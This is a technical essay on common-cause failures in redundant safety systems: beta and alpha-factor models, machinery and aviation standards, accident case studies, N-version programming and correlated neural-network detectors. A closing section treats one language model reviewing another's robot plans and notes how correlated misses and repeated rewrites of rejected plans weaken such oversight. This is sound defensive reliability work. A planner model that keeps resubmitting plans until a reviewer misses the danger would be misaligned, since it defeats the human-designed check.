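The model can also overstate the benefit of more reliable parts. If designers buy parts with a tenth of the failure rate and leave $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula reduces the shared failure rate to a tenth as well. That is right only if shared causes also make the new parts fail a tenth as often. A more durable processor, for example, doesn't prevent failures caused by a flaw in the software that both channels run. In the table's third row, only the separate failures have become rarer, so the true $\beta$ has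 risen from 10% to 53%.

In this example, the second channel makes dangerous failures nine times rarer, but it would make them 114 times rarer if there were no shared causes. Hauke and colleagues write that a $\beta$ of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy, which slightly overstates the loss here.

Ratings of real hardware depend heavily on the assumed $\beta$. ISO 13849-1 lets designers claim a mean time to dangerous failure of at most 2,500 years for a category 4 channel, equivalent to $4.6 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour. With the standard's assumed $\beta$ of 2%, shared failures contribute $9.1 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour. Siemens' figure for the detection part of its emergency stop is $9.06 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, so nearly all of that figure seems to come from the assumed $\beta$.

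The contactors in the same emergency stop came out five times worse under IEC 62061 than under ISO 13849-1, probably because of the choice of $\beta$. Ding and colleagues report that the calculation under IEC 62061 uses a $\beta$ of 10%, five times the 2% underlying ISO 13849-1. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine safety* that machine builders can choose between the two standards.

### Counting how many channels fail

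With three or more channels, a shared cause may disable only some of them. The alpha-factor model accounts for this with a set of factors $\alpha_k$, each the fraction of failure events in which exactly $k$ channels failed.

Suppose engineers have records of 100 failure events in systems with three channels (the figures are invented). One channel failed in 90 events, two failed in 8, and all three failed in 2, so $\alpha_1 = 0.90$, $\alpha_2 = 0.08$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.02$. A system that needs only one working channel would have failed in 2 of these events. A system with two-out-of-three voting would have failed in 10.

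A single $\beta$ can't represent this difference. The 100 events contain 112 channel failures, 22 of which happened together with others, so $\beta$ is about 20%. The beta model treats every shared failure as a loss of all three channels, so it counts those 22 failures as about 7 events and predicts about 7 system failures for either design. That overestimates failures of the system that needs only one channel and underestimates failures of the one that votes.

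*Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) reports that the beta-factor model is still the most widely used. The model needs only one number, and most engineers have too few records to estimate several.

### How five fields check for shared causes

| Field | What engineers ask | Evidence | Number produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | How often have such components failed together? Could one software error disable all protection channels? | Event records from many plants; an analysis of diversity for software | Alpha factors with uncertainty ranges for hardware |
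| Process industry (IEC 61508-6) | How well do design and procedures protect these channels from shared causes? | A long scored checklist | A $\beta$ between 0.5% and 10% |
| Machinery (ISO 13849-1) | Does the design reach 65 of 100 points? | Eight measures, each fully met or not | Pass or fail, with a pass standing for a $\beta$ of 2% |
| Civil aviation (ARP4761A) | Could one error, one location or one outside event defeat several systems? | Design reviews, inspections by zone, tracing of specific events | None for the shared cause itself |
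| Cars (ISO 26262) | What do two supposedly independent elements have in common? | A dependent failure analysis | None |

Nuclear engineers rely most on records of past failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a database of events in which similar components, such as pumps or diesel generators, failed together. Analysts read each report and judge how many components failed, how close together in time they failed, and how likely it is that the failures shared a cause. They use these judgments to estimate alpha factors.

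Such records provide little evidence about new software. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) quotes a 2011 NRC guide on this risk. According to the guide, a design error in the software of redundant channels could disable the whole safety function, and some form of diversity may be necessary. In 2023, the NRC widened its policy so that applicants can also use risk analysis to argue for protective measures other than diversity.

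In the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants, engineers can estimate $\beta$ with a checklist in IEC 61508-6. They score measures such as separation, diversity and maintenance procedures, then convert the total score into a $\beta$. For software, Part 3 of IEC 61508 requires engineers to analyse common causes of failure and defend effectively against the credible ones. But Ashmore and colleagues quote the standard's warning that no algorithm for combining defences will be correct for every application.

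ISO 13849-1 has a shorter version of the checklist. Hauke and colleagues list these scores from the 2015 edition:

| Measure | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of signal paths | 15 | Separate cables, each with its own shielding |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | One programmable channel and one hard-wired channel |
| Protection against overloads | 15 | Limits on voltage, current, pressure and temperature |
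| Well-tried components | 5 | A type of relay with a long record in similar uses |
| Failure analysis during development | 5 | Designers list the ways each part can fail and change the design accordingly |
| Training of designers | 5 | A course on common causes and their consequences |
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 | Filters for hydraulic fluid, or interference tests for electronics |
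| Protection against other environmental influences | 10 | Resistance to heat, shock, vibration and humidity |

Each measure gets either all of its points or none. Designs in categories 2, 3 and 4 need at least 65 points, and a design with 65 gets the same $\beta$ as one with 100. Category 2 designs have only one working channel, but the requirement still applies to them because a shared cause could disable both that channel and the equipment that tests it.

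The 2023 edition keeps this annex and explains the measures in more detail. DGUV notes that designers usually assess each subsystem separately, and that they must consider foreseeable misuse and document their assessment. Designers who want a different $\beta$ can use the formulas ISO published in 2026, which include the common-cause factor as a parameter.

Aviation engineers look for single causes that could trigger all the inputs to an AND gate in a fault tree at once. The current guide, ARP4761A from 2023, describes three analyses for this. In a common mode analysis, engineers take components that are supposed to fail independently and look for a shared design, manufacturing process, maintenance procedure or environment. In a zonal analysis, they go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and check whether a leak, a hot pipe or a loose part could damage neighbouring systems. In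 a particular risk analysis, they pick one event, such as a burst tyre, a fire or a bird strike, and trace everything it could damage.

All three would work on a robot. A zonal analysis of the fetching robot might show that the cables for both stopping channels run through the same hinge. In a particular risk analysis, the engineers might trace where a litre of spilled coolant would flow through the chassis.

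None of the three gives a probability for a shared software error. A US military handbook sets a target of $10^{-9}$ for common mode failures in flight controls, but Ashmore and colleagues found no detailed advice in it on protecting against them. They also explain that DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, includes a warning that software written in several versions can share errors from any process completed before the versions diverge, such as writing the requirements. Because it is usually impossible to measure how different the versions are, developers mostly use them as extra protection on top of the standard's other requirements.

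Car developers can save a lot of work by showing that redundant elements are independent. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D (the most demanding). Through ASIL decomposition, a developer can split one ASIL D requirement between two redundant elements and build each to ASIL B, provided that a dependent failure analysis shows they are sufficiently independent. According to Julitz and colleagues, the standard's current edition, from 2018, requires developers to consider shared inputs, communication, interfaces and resources, components of identical type, systematic coupling, and insufficient immunity to the environment.

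Machinery rules allow a similar relaxation. Hauke and colleagues explain that if two channels run software with different code, design and even specifications, the developers of a PL e function can follow the less strict software requirements for PL d. If the claim of independence is wrong, the channels can fail together, and each is also less carefully built than it would have been alone.

### Three accidents with different shared causes

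#### Ariane 501: the same software twice

In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement, with identical hardware and software. A number in the software grew too large for its format, and the active unit shut down as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, as Ashmore and colleagues recount.

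The software came from Ariane 4, whose different trajectory kept that number small. The official inquiry board criticised a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures, which an identical backup does help against.

Ariane 5's designers already knew that its inertial reference units were identical, so a common mode analysis would only have identified shared software they knew about. To find the flaw, they would have had to check whether the software's assumptions still held on the new trajectory. The inquiry board concluded that a test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the flaw.

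A points score would have been less useful, because two identical units can earn up to 80 points on the machinery checklist without any points for diversity. Software with a good record on an older rocket might even look well-tried.

#### XL Airways Germany 888T: the majority was wrong

In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. French investigators found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water a few days earlier without protecting the sensors as the procedure required. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight, so both kept reporting nearly the same angle.

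The flight computers used the two sensors that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. When the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its stall protection, the system didn't activate because the two frozen sensors still indicated a normal angle. The aircraft stalled and the crew could not recover.

The beta-factor model doesn't describe this case well, because it assumes that a shared cause disables all three sensors. An alpha-factor model would include the loss of two of the three, but only if somebody had recorded similar events.

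The machinery checklist has 25 points for contamination and interference, but a designer would probably award them for seals and filters without thinking of a worker with a hose. A common mode analysis that covers maintenance is more likely to catch that hazard, because it prompts the analyst to ask what the same crew does to all three sensors on the same day. One remedy is to have different people service the sensors, or the same people on different days. Another is to compare the sensors with a measurement that doesn't depend on them, such as an estimate from airspeed and weight.

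#### United 232: three systems in one tail

In July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a DC-10 burst on a flight from Denver to Chicago. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. Each system had its own fluid and pipes, but all three ran through the tail. Fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the damage around the engine disabled the third. The pilots steered with the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, but more than 110 of the 296 people on board died in the crash landing.

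This was a common-cause failure of the hydraulic systems and also a cascade that began in the engine. Engineers could not have predicted it from the failure rates of pumps and pipes, because none of them was faulty. Particular risk analysis suits such cases well. The engineer assumes that the disk bursts, draws the possible paths of the fragments, and checks whether they cross all three systems. In a zonal analysis, the engineer would notice that pipes from all three systems run close together.

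A design could lose the machinery checklist's 15 points for separation and still pass with 85. No other single item is essential either, since a design can reach 75 even without the 25 points for contamination and interference. Adding up points has a basic weakness, because good shielding can make up for poor separation in the score even though it wouldn't have stopped the fragments.

### How much of this is expert judgement?

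Critics object that the scores and $\beta$ values rest on opinion. Hauke and colleagues concede much of this. They say it is virtually impossible to calculate $\beta$ precisely for a specific control system, and they describe the machinery checklist as a compromise that engineers can justify "empirically, but not scientifically". For example, nobody has shown that diversity should count for 20 points and separation for 15.

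Govardhan Rao found 20 different beta-factor models in the literature. She argues that the checklist questions in IEC 61508 reflect the technology available when experts wrote the standard, and that the resulting estimates are often too high. In historical railway safety data, most common-cause failures came from operation, while the standard concentrates on design. A checklist can therefore give a cautious $\beta$ and still direct designers' effort to the wrong defences, a pattern that the frozen sensors fit.

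Engineers can check their judgements against failure records, as the nuclear industry does. But shared failures are rare, so even good records leave a wide range of plausible values for $\beta$. Suppose a company has recorded 60 failure events in two-channel systems, and both channels failed in 3 of them. That makes 63 channel failures, 6 of them shared, so the estimate of $\beta$ is 9.5%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson limits are about 2% and 24%, so the data would be compatible with both the 2% behind ISO 13849-1 and the 10% that Siemens used under IEC 62061.

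Pooling records from many sites narrows this range but mixes equipment with different designs and maintenance. Someone also has to decide whether two sensor failures in the same week had one cause or two. Engineers usually remove the cause of a serious shared failure, so old records may describe a problem that no longer exists.

Long service without a joint failure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as the aircraft touched down in Taipei. Ashmore and colleagues report that it lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without another such event. Even 8.7 million flights without any joint failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that such failures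 occur less than once in 2.9 million flights.

It therefore makes sense to use a $\beta$ value as a rough allowance for shared causes that nobody has identified. If engineers know of a specific shared cause, such as a common power supply, they should put it in the fault tree with its own failure rate. Scoring 65 points is much better than not looking for shared causes at all, but it doesn't show that $\beta$ is 2% in a particular machine.

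For learned detectors, even this limited field evidence isn't available yet. Engineers can't use a $\beta$ estimated from valves or relays to predict how often two neural networks will miss the same person.

### Two detectors that learned from the same pictures

Suppose the designers of the fetching robot add a second camera-based person detector. It comes from another manufacturer and has its own camera, cable, computer and power supply. Both manufacturers trained their networks on the same public dataset, in which almost everyone stands or walks upright. Both detectors therefore tend to miss people who crouch.

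The designers now go through the machinery checklist. The table gives the score from a generous assessor, who accepts ordinary evidence, and from a strict one, who withholds points wherever the shared training data could justify doing so.

| Measure | Generous | Strict | Could it reveal the shared data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 15 | 15 | No, the cables and computers are separate |
| Diversity | 20 | 0 | Only if the assessor looks beyond the manufacturer's name |
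| Overload protection | 15 | 15 | No |
| Well-tried components | 0 | 0 | No |
| Failure analysis | 5 | 0 | Yes, if the analysts treat a missed person as a failure and trace it to the data |
| Training of designers | 5 | 0 | Indirectly, if the course covers training data |
| Contamination and interference | 25 | 25 | No |
| Other environmental influences | 10 | 10 | No |
| Total | 95 | 65 | |

Neither assessor gives points for well-tried components, because a neural network is hard to call well-tried. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition does not let complex components count as well-tried.

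The generous assessor has good grounds for awarding the diversity points, because Hauke and colleagues list buying components from different manufacturers as an example for this item. But the pair passes even with the strict assessor, with exactly 65 points. The three measures that could reveal the shared data are worth 30 points together, and a design can lose 35 and still pass. An assessor who recognises the problem and withholds all 30 points may therefore still have to pass the design.

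The detectors may share more than 2% of their misses. If each detector misses one person in 1,000, a $\beta$ of 2% means that both miss about one in 48,000. If the shared dataset causes half of each detector's misses, both miss one in 2,000, which is 24 times as many. Half isn't an extreme assumption, because Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.6 between small image classifiers even with separate training data.

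The standard's calculation doesn't support such a use of $\beta$ anyway. Hauke and colleagues stress that $PFH_D$ covers only random failures, not systematic ones. The calculated rate for the pair therefore leaves out cases where both detectors miss a crouching person, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The standard's rules for software are more relevant to this problem. For standard components with embedded software, Hauke and colleagues say that two products of the same kind from different manufacturers don't normally count as diverse without further information, because both may contain the same software. The same argument applies to two detectors trained on the same pictures. But the software chapter has no specific requirements for AI, so assessors have to make that connection themselves.

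The aviation and automotive methods would probably find the shared dataset sooner. Both manufacturers relied on the same process of collecting and labelling pictures before their designs diverged, and DO-178C places common errors at that stage. In a dependent failure analysis for a car, the dataset would fit under systematic coupling. The analyst would still need to know what data the detectors were trained on, which a manufacturer may not disclose.

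Designers can add questions to the checklist. They can ask each manufacturer which datasets, pre-trained networks and labelling instructions it used, and which postures, clothes and lighting were rare in the data. The answers help designers choose which scenes to test, but to find out how many misses the detectors share, they have to run both on the same scenes and count the people that both miss.

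## Diverse channels: software versions, sensors and neural networks

Diversity means building channels differently so that they are less likely to fail on the same occasions. Researchers have counted joint failures since the 1980s, mostly in ordinary programs and small image classifiers, not in person detectors, and their counts show how much diversity helps. Channels can differ in several ways, but each way still leaves them with something in common.

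| What differs | Example on the fetching robot | What the channels may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | Two companies each write a person detector | The specification and common professional habits |
| Algorithm | One detector recognises human shapes, another measures depth and flags anything that rises from the floor | The images and the lighting |
| Training data | Two detectors learn from different pictures | Labelling rules, and postures that are rare in both sets |
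| Network architecture | Two detectors have different kinds of layers | The training pictures |
| Physical principle | A camera records light from the scene, a scanner times its own laser pulses | The viewpoint, so a rack can block both |

Designers often combine diverse channels. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) pairs an AI perception path for cars with a fallback path that uses no AI. Such paths can become less separate during development. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reviews several architectures of this kind and, for one of them, lists intertwined development of the normal and safety perception as a risk.

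### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Voting among separately written versions of a program is usually called N-version programming. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every version.

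Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on one million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already run on several million test cases, and counted any discrepancy as a failure. The versions were reliable; six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007.

To test independence, they calculated how often more than one version should fail on the same input. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, the chances that no version fails and that exactly one fails are

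$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and the chance of two or more failures is $1 - P_0 - P_1$. With the measured failure rates, this gives about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

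The tenfold excess is a total over all 27 versions, and individual pairs differed enormously. Knight and Leveson list the joint failures for every pair with one version from each university. Four of those pairs show the range:

| Virginia version | Irvine version | Joint failures expected under independence | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323 failures) | No. 20 (936 failures) | 0.3 | 323 |
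| No. 3 (2,297 failures) | No. 20 (936 failures) | 2 | 325 |
| No. 6 (1,149 failures) | No. 22 (9,656 failures) | 11 | 15 |
| No. 7 (71 failures) | No. 22 (9,656 failures) | 0.7 | 0 |

Version 20 failed on every input that made version 8 fail, so it would have been useless as a backup for version 8, even though the two programmers worked at opposite ends of the country. Versions 6 and 22 failed together about as often as they would have if their failures were independent.

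About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers at limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same faults as others.

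### The critics, and what voting gained

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's method for its result. They objected that the student programmers had written small programs without strict development rules, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. In their own project, only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance.

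Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They had seen this in their own versions, and Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied those faults further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found no evidence that the UCLA project had tested independence. Their versions also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Finally, NASA had led a project with 20 versions, written under rules close to those the critics recommended. The analysis of that project, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, and one of the critics took part in it.

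The critics were right that small student programs may not represent industrial software, and Knight and Leveson had already said that their result might not extend to other applications. But the critics had no data showing that versions failed independently. The argument went on for years. Lyu, who had been one of the critics, and his coauthors Cai and Vouk still call fault correlation debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

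The reply also reports how much voting helped in the experiments that measured it. The last column of the table below gives the two-out-of-three formula's result for three equally reliable, independent versions.

| Experiment | Failure rate of one version | Failure rate of three with voting | Measured improvement | Improvement under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 18 times | about 480 times |
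| NASA, 20 versions | 0.006 | 0.0002 | about 30 times | about 56 times |
| Kelly at UCLA, 18 versions | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |

Voting among good versions clearly helped, but the gain was smaller than predicted, by a factor of 27 in one experiment and about 2 in another. These factors are rough because the published rates are rounded to one or two digits, and Kelly may also have chosen difficult inputs. Nobody could have known the size of the shortfall without running the versions together. More such data may come soon because, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough for people to experiment again.

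### What the Airbus record shows

Supporters of diverse software often cite the Airbus A310, in which two different programs on separate processors control the slats and flaps. Knight and Leveson write that the system disconnects if the two outputs differ by more than a set amount for too long, and that the crew can then continue and land safely using backup procedures. The comparison only has to detect that something is wrong, so the designers don't need a third version to decide which program is right. The fetching robot could use the same arrangement wherever stopping is safe.

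The A320, in service since 1988, runs its flight controls on two types of computer with different processors, and each computer has separately written command and monitoring software. These aircraft have flown for decades without a known crash caused by the diverse versions failing together.

A clean record like this limits how frequent joint failures can be, but it doesn't show how much of the safety comes from diversity, because Airbus also specified, reviewed and tested each version with great care. Boeing's 777 runs one program on three types of processor in its primary flight computers, and nothing in its record indicates that this was a mistake. To credit diversity, an engineer would need to know how often one version failed while the other worked. If one version had failed alone 50 times and there had been no joint failures, the engineer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than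 6% of such failures are shared. If no version had ever failed in flight, the record would contain no evidence about diversity.

Comparing two versions can also cause a shared failure. Investigators of the A330 landing at Taipei found that small timing differences between the command and monitoring channels had caused each of the three primary computers to detect a disagreement between its own channels. The secondary computers, which have a different design, kept the control surfaces working.

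### Neural networks that were made to differ

Developers of automated cars have a strong incentive to assume that channels fail independently, because the assumption reduces the testing they need. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the saving for a company that wants to show that its perception system is safer than a human driver. German traffic statistics for 2019 imply at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident. In the best case the team considers, the car has to be ten times as safe and perception errors may account for half of the remaining risk, so perception may cause one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 15 billion kilometres without such an accident, or $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ frames at one labelled frame every ten metres.

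Suppose the car has two independent detectors, and perception fails only if both fail on the same kilometre. Each is then allowed to fail once every $\sqrt{5 \times 10^9} \approx 71{,}000$ kilometres. Testing both takes about 522,000 kilometres, or 52 million frames. At the lowest labelling cost Gottschalk and colleagues assume, the total falls from more than a trillion euros to about 40 million.

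To see whether networks behave like this, they trained pairs of small image classifiers and made the two networks increasingly different in steps. The tasks were recognising handwritten letters and sorting tiny colour photographs into ten classes. The table gives the correlation between the two networks' errors. The share of images that both got wrong follows from that correlation and the networks' average accuracy.

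| What differed between the two networks | Letters: correlation | Letters: both wrong | Photos: correlation | Photos: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three below | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.73 | 22% |
| Method of setting the starting values | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.74 | 23% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.66 | 26% |
| All three | 0.58 | 6.5% | 0.65 | 26% |

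Only separate training data lowered the correlation noticeably, to around 0.60 for the most diverse pairs. But it also made the individual networks less accurate, with error rates rising from 9% to 10% on letters and from 28% to 34% on photos. The two effects cancelled out on letters, but on photos the most diverse pair was wrong together more often than the least diverse one, so a lower correlation does not prove that a pair is safer.

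Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to disagree by adding a penalty whenever one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% by almost one percentage point. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. With five networks, a strong penalty left one of them with an accuracy of 39%. Its errors no longer matched those of the best network, mainly because it made so many errors that the best network did not.

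Giving the networks different inputs helped more. In another experiment, each of five networks saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.24 without any penalty. All five networks were wrong on about 3% of the digits. Each network was wrong about a quarter of the time, so if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only about 0.1%.

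These results come from simple networks and images 16 to 32 pixels across, with error rates far too high for a person detector. Rarer misses, such as one in 10,000 people, might be shared more often if they come from the few scenes that every network gets wrong, or less often if they come from quirks of one network. Comparable counts of joint misses on roads or in workplaces are hard to find. Recent work on cars mostly concerns how to allow for dependence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses a binomial model, which treats sensor errors as independent, and a beta-binomial model, in which the chance of an error varies between occasions so that errors cluster. It requires engineers to analyse whether the channels are independent, and either verify that they are or allow for dependence in the model.

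### Conditions that defeat several sensors at once

Suppose the designers of the fetching robot add a radar to its camera and laser scanner, hoping it will work where the other two don't. The table lists typical tendencies, which vary between products.

| Condition | Camera | Laser scanner | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Misses people | Works | Works |
| Low sun shining into the sensor | Misses people | Works, or stops the robot | Works |
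| Steam or thick dust | Misses people | Stops the robot, or misses people if it filters out such echoes | Mostly works |
| Someone leans into the aisle above the scanner's beam | Works | Misses the person | Works if its field of view is tall enough |
| Someone stands still among metal racks | Works | Works | May miss the person |
| Someone is hidden behind a rack | Misses the person | Misses the person | Misses the person |
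| Wet floor | Works | Works | Works, but the robot brakes too late |

It matters whether a sensor fails by stopping the robot or by missing a person. For example, a scanner that stops the robot in steam protects people the camera can't see. If the designers tune the scanner to ignore steam because it stops the robot too often, the same cloud can keep both the scanner and the camera from detecting a person. A two-out-of-three vote would then fail even though the radar still works.

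The rack blocks all three sensors because they share the same viewpoint. A camera on the ceiling could see the person even if it used the same kind of chip and software as the one on the robot. In a workshop, adding a sensor with a different viewpoint may well help more than adding one that works on a different physical principle.

An example from BMW's safety framework shows how much the independence assumption contributes. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, imagine a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a radar that between them decide by a two-out-of-three vote whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and independence then gives

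$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

for the vote. They note that testing the whole system directly would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as much data. But if the same 1,000 encounters contain no failed vote, they support an estimate of only about one in 1,000 without the assumption. The rest of the improvement comes from assuming that pedestrians who are hard for one sensor are no harder for the others.

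Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis. Later they look for coupling factors, which are conditions that affect several channels, and keep them in the model even if their effect on each channel is weak. For example, rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance, so treating the two distances as independent could underestimate the risk.

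They also show how to search for such factors. In a constructed example with four factors, 100 experiments that changed one factor at a time did not reveal the effect of an obstacle's orientation. Another 96 experiments, planned to cover all 16 combinations, revealed both this effect and its interaction with speed. For the fetching robot, this suggests testing dark overalls, crouching and steam together as well as separately.

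### Mobileye's case for testing two systems separately

Mobileye, which makes driving systems for cars, builds its validation strategy on physical diversity. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* and the company's description of its safety methodology contain an argument with four premises:

1. One subsystem uses only cameras, the other only radar and lidar, and each detects everything the car needs to know about.
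2. Perception errors are well defined, because people agree on whether there is a car ahead. Mobileye counts those that would inevitably cause a crash.
3. The probability that both subsystems miss a critical object is the product of their separate probabilities.
4. Each subsystem can therefore have a much lower reliability target, so tens of thousands of hours of test data are enough instead of hundreds of millions.

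Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) reports two separate fleets of test cars, one driving on cameras alone and one on radar and lidar alone. This is a stronger form of redundancy than ordinary sensor fusion, which combines data from all the sensors into one picture of the surroundings. The separation has limits, since neither radar nor lidar can read the colour of a traffic light, so the radar-lidar car needs another source for that.

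The second premise depends on how the test data are labelled. If the people who label the data overlook a child half hidden by a parked van, and both subsystems also miss the child, the test records no error. Training both subsystems on data labelled under the same rules can also lead them to ignore the same things.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same time. But the same water could damage both phones, just as the same weather, blocked views and unusual obstacles could affect both subsystems on a car. An article on MacSurfer gives the company's figures as one error in 30,000 hours for each subsystem, which multiply to about one in a billion hours for both, and questions whether the failures are independent.

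The multiplication also has a unit problem, because 30,000 hours times 30,000 hours gives square hours. The result makes sense only if each hour counts as one trial. If errors last a second and must overlap to cause a crash, independent subsystems would fail together far less often than the company calculated. But any realistic dependence between the subsystems matters much more than this. If 1% of the camera subsystem's errors coincide with an error of the other subsystem, both fail together once in 3 million hours, 300 times as often as in the company's calculation.

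*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a more careful, formal version of the argument. It assumes only that joint failures are at most $c$ times as frequent as they would be if the channels failed independently, and concludes that about $10^5$ test examples can replace $10^9$. This works if $c$ is small, but in the example with 1% overlap, $c$ is 300.

Testing the subsystems separately saves no driving if the overlap in their errors must also be measured. To show with 95% confidence that the overlap is below 1%, Mobileye would need about 300 camera errors without a single joint one, which would take 9 million hours at one camera error in 30,000 hours. But 9 million hours without a joint error would show directly that joint errors occur less than once in 3 million hours. Gottschalk and colleagues find more generally that demonstrating a low enough correlation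 takes about as much data as the direct test. Cars that carry both subsystems could provide this evidence, but separate fleets can't, because they never meet the same situation at the same time.

Even if perception met its target, an error in driving policy could still cause a failure, because both subsystems feed the same policy. According to Mobileye, each subsystem's picture of the surroundings passes through the company's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, a set of rules for safe distances and responses. If the rules underestimate how hard the car ahead can brake, the car will follow too closely whichever subsystem it uses. Mobileye treats driving policy separately and aims for no failures there, so this objection doesn't undermine the billion-hour figure, which covers only perception. The car also has to decide what to do when its subsystems disagree. *The Safety Shell* warns that,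 in a related design, many harmless differences between two perception systems can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle.

### Measuring the credit for a second channel

Engineers can provoke rare errors instead of waiting for them. They stage difficult scenes until the first channel has failed many times, run the second channel on the same scenes, and count how many of the first channel's failures it catches.

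Suppose the designers of the fetching robot collect 300 separate scenes in which the camera detector misses a person, and the scanner also misses the person in 6 of them. The scanner's miss rate in such scenes is then about 2%, or at most about 4% with 95% confidence. Based on the 4% limit, adding the scanner makes missed people at least 25 times rarer. If the scanner misses one person in 10,000 overall, the product rule would give a factor of 10,000.

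The factor of 25 holds only if the staged scenes resemble the workshop scenes in which the detector fails. If most of its real misses happen in the narrow aisle, most of the 300 staged scenes have to be set there too.

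## Language models used to check other language models

Designers can add a second language model to catch dangerous plans that scanners and radar cannot detect, such as handing someone a knife blade first. The planner writes the steps for a task, and the reviewer reads them before the robot moves, then approves the plan or sends it back. The reviewer may be a different model from the planner, or the same model given a new prompt to identify how the plan could hurt someone. Bhardwaj and colleagues remark that when one agent reviews another's work, both very often run the same model.

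### When a reviewer counts as redundancy

Suppose the planner writes a dangerous plan for one hazardous request in 50, and the reviewer misses one dangerous plan in 20 (both figures are invented). Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that a dangerous plan reaches the robot for one hazardous request in 1,000, but this estimate is correct only under several conditions.

The reviewing model needs the information that reveals the danger. If it reads the same description of the scene as the planning model, and the person detector has missed someone, even an excellent reviewer will approve the plan.

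The robot must also follow the reviewing model's decision. If the planner keeps rewriting a rejected plan, the reviewing model has a new chance to miss the danger each time. If each version has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance that a dangerous plan is approved within ten versions is about 40%, so designers should limit the number of attempts.

Finally, the reviewer must be as good at spotting this planner's mistakes as it was at spotting those in the test that produced its miss rate. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this condition in a formula similar to Littlewood and Miller's. The chance that a danger gets through is the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive if the planner tends to go wrong in the same situations where the reviewer tends to miss the danger. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing the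 reviewer's miss rate on the planner's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from other sources. If the ratio is 1, multiplying the two failure rates is correct.

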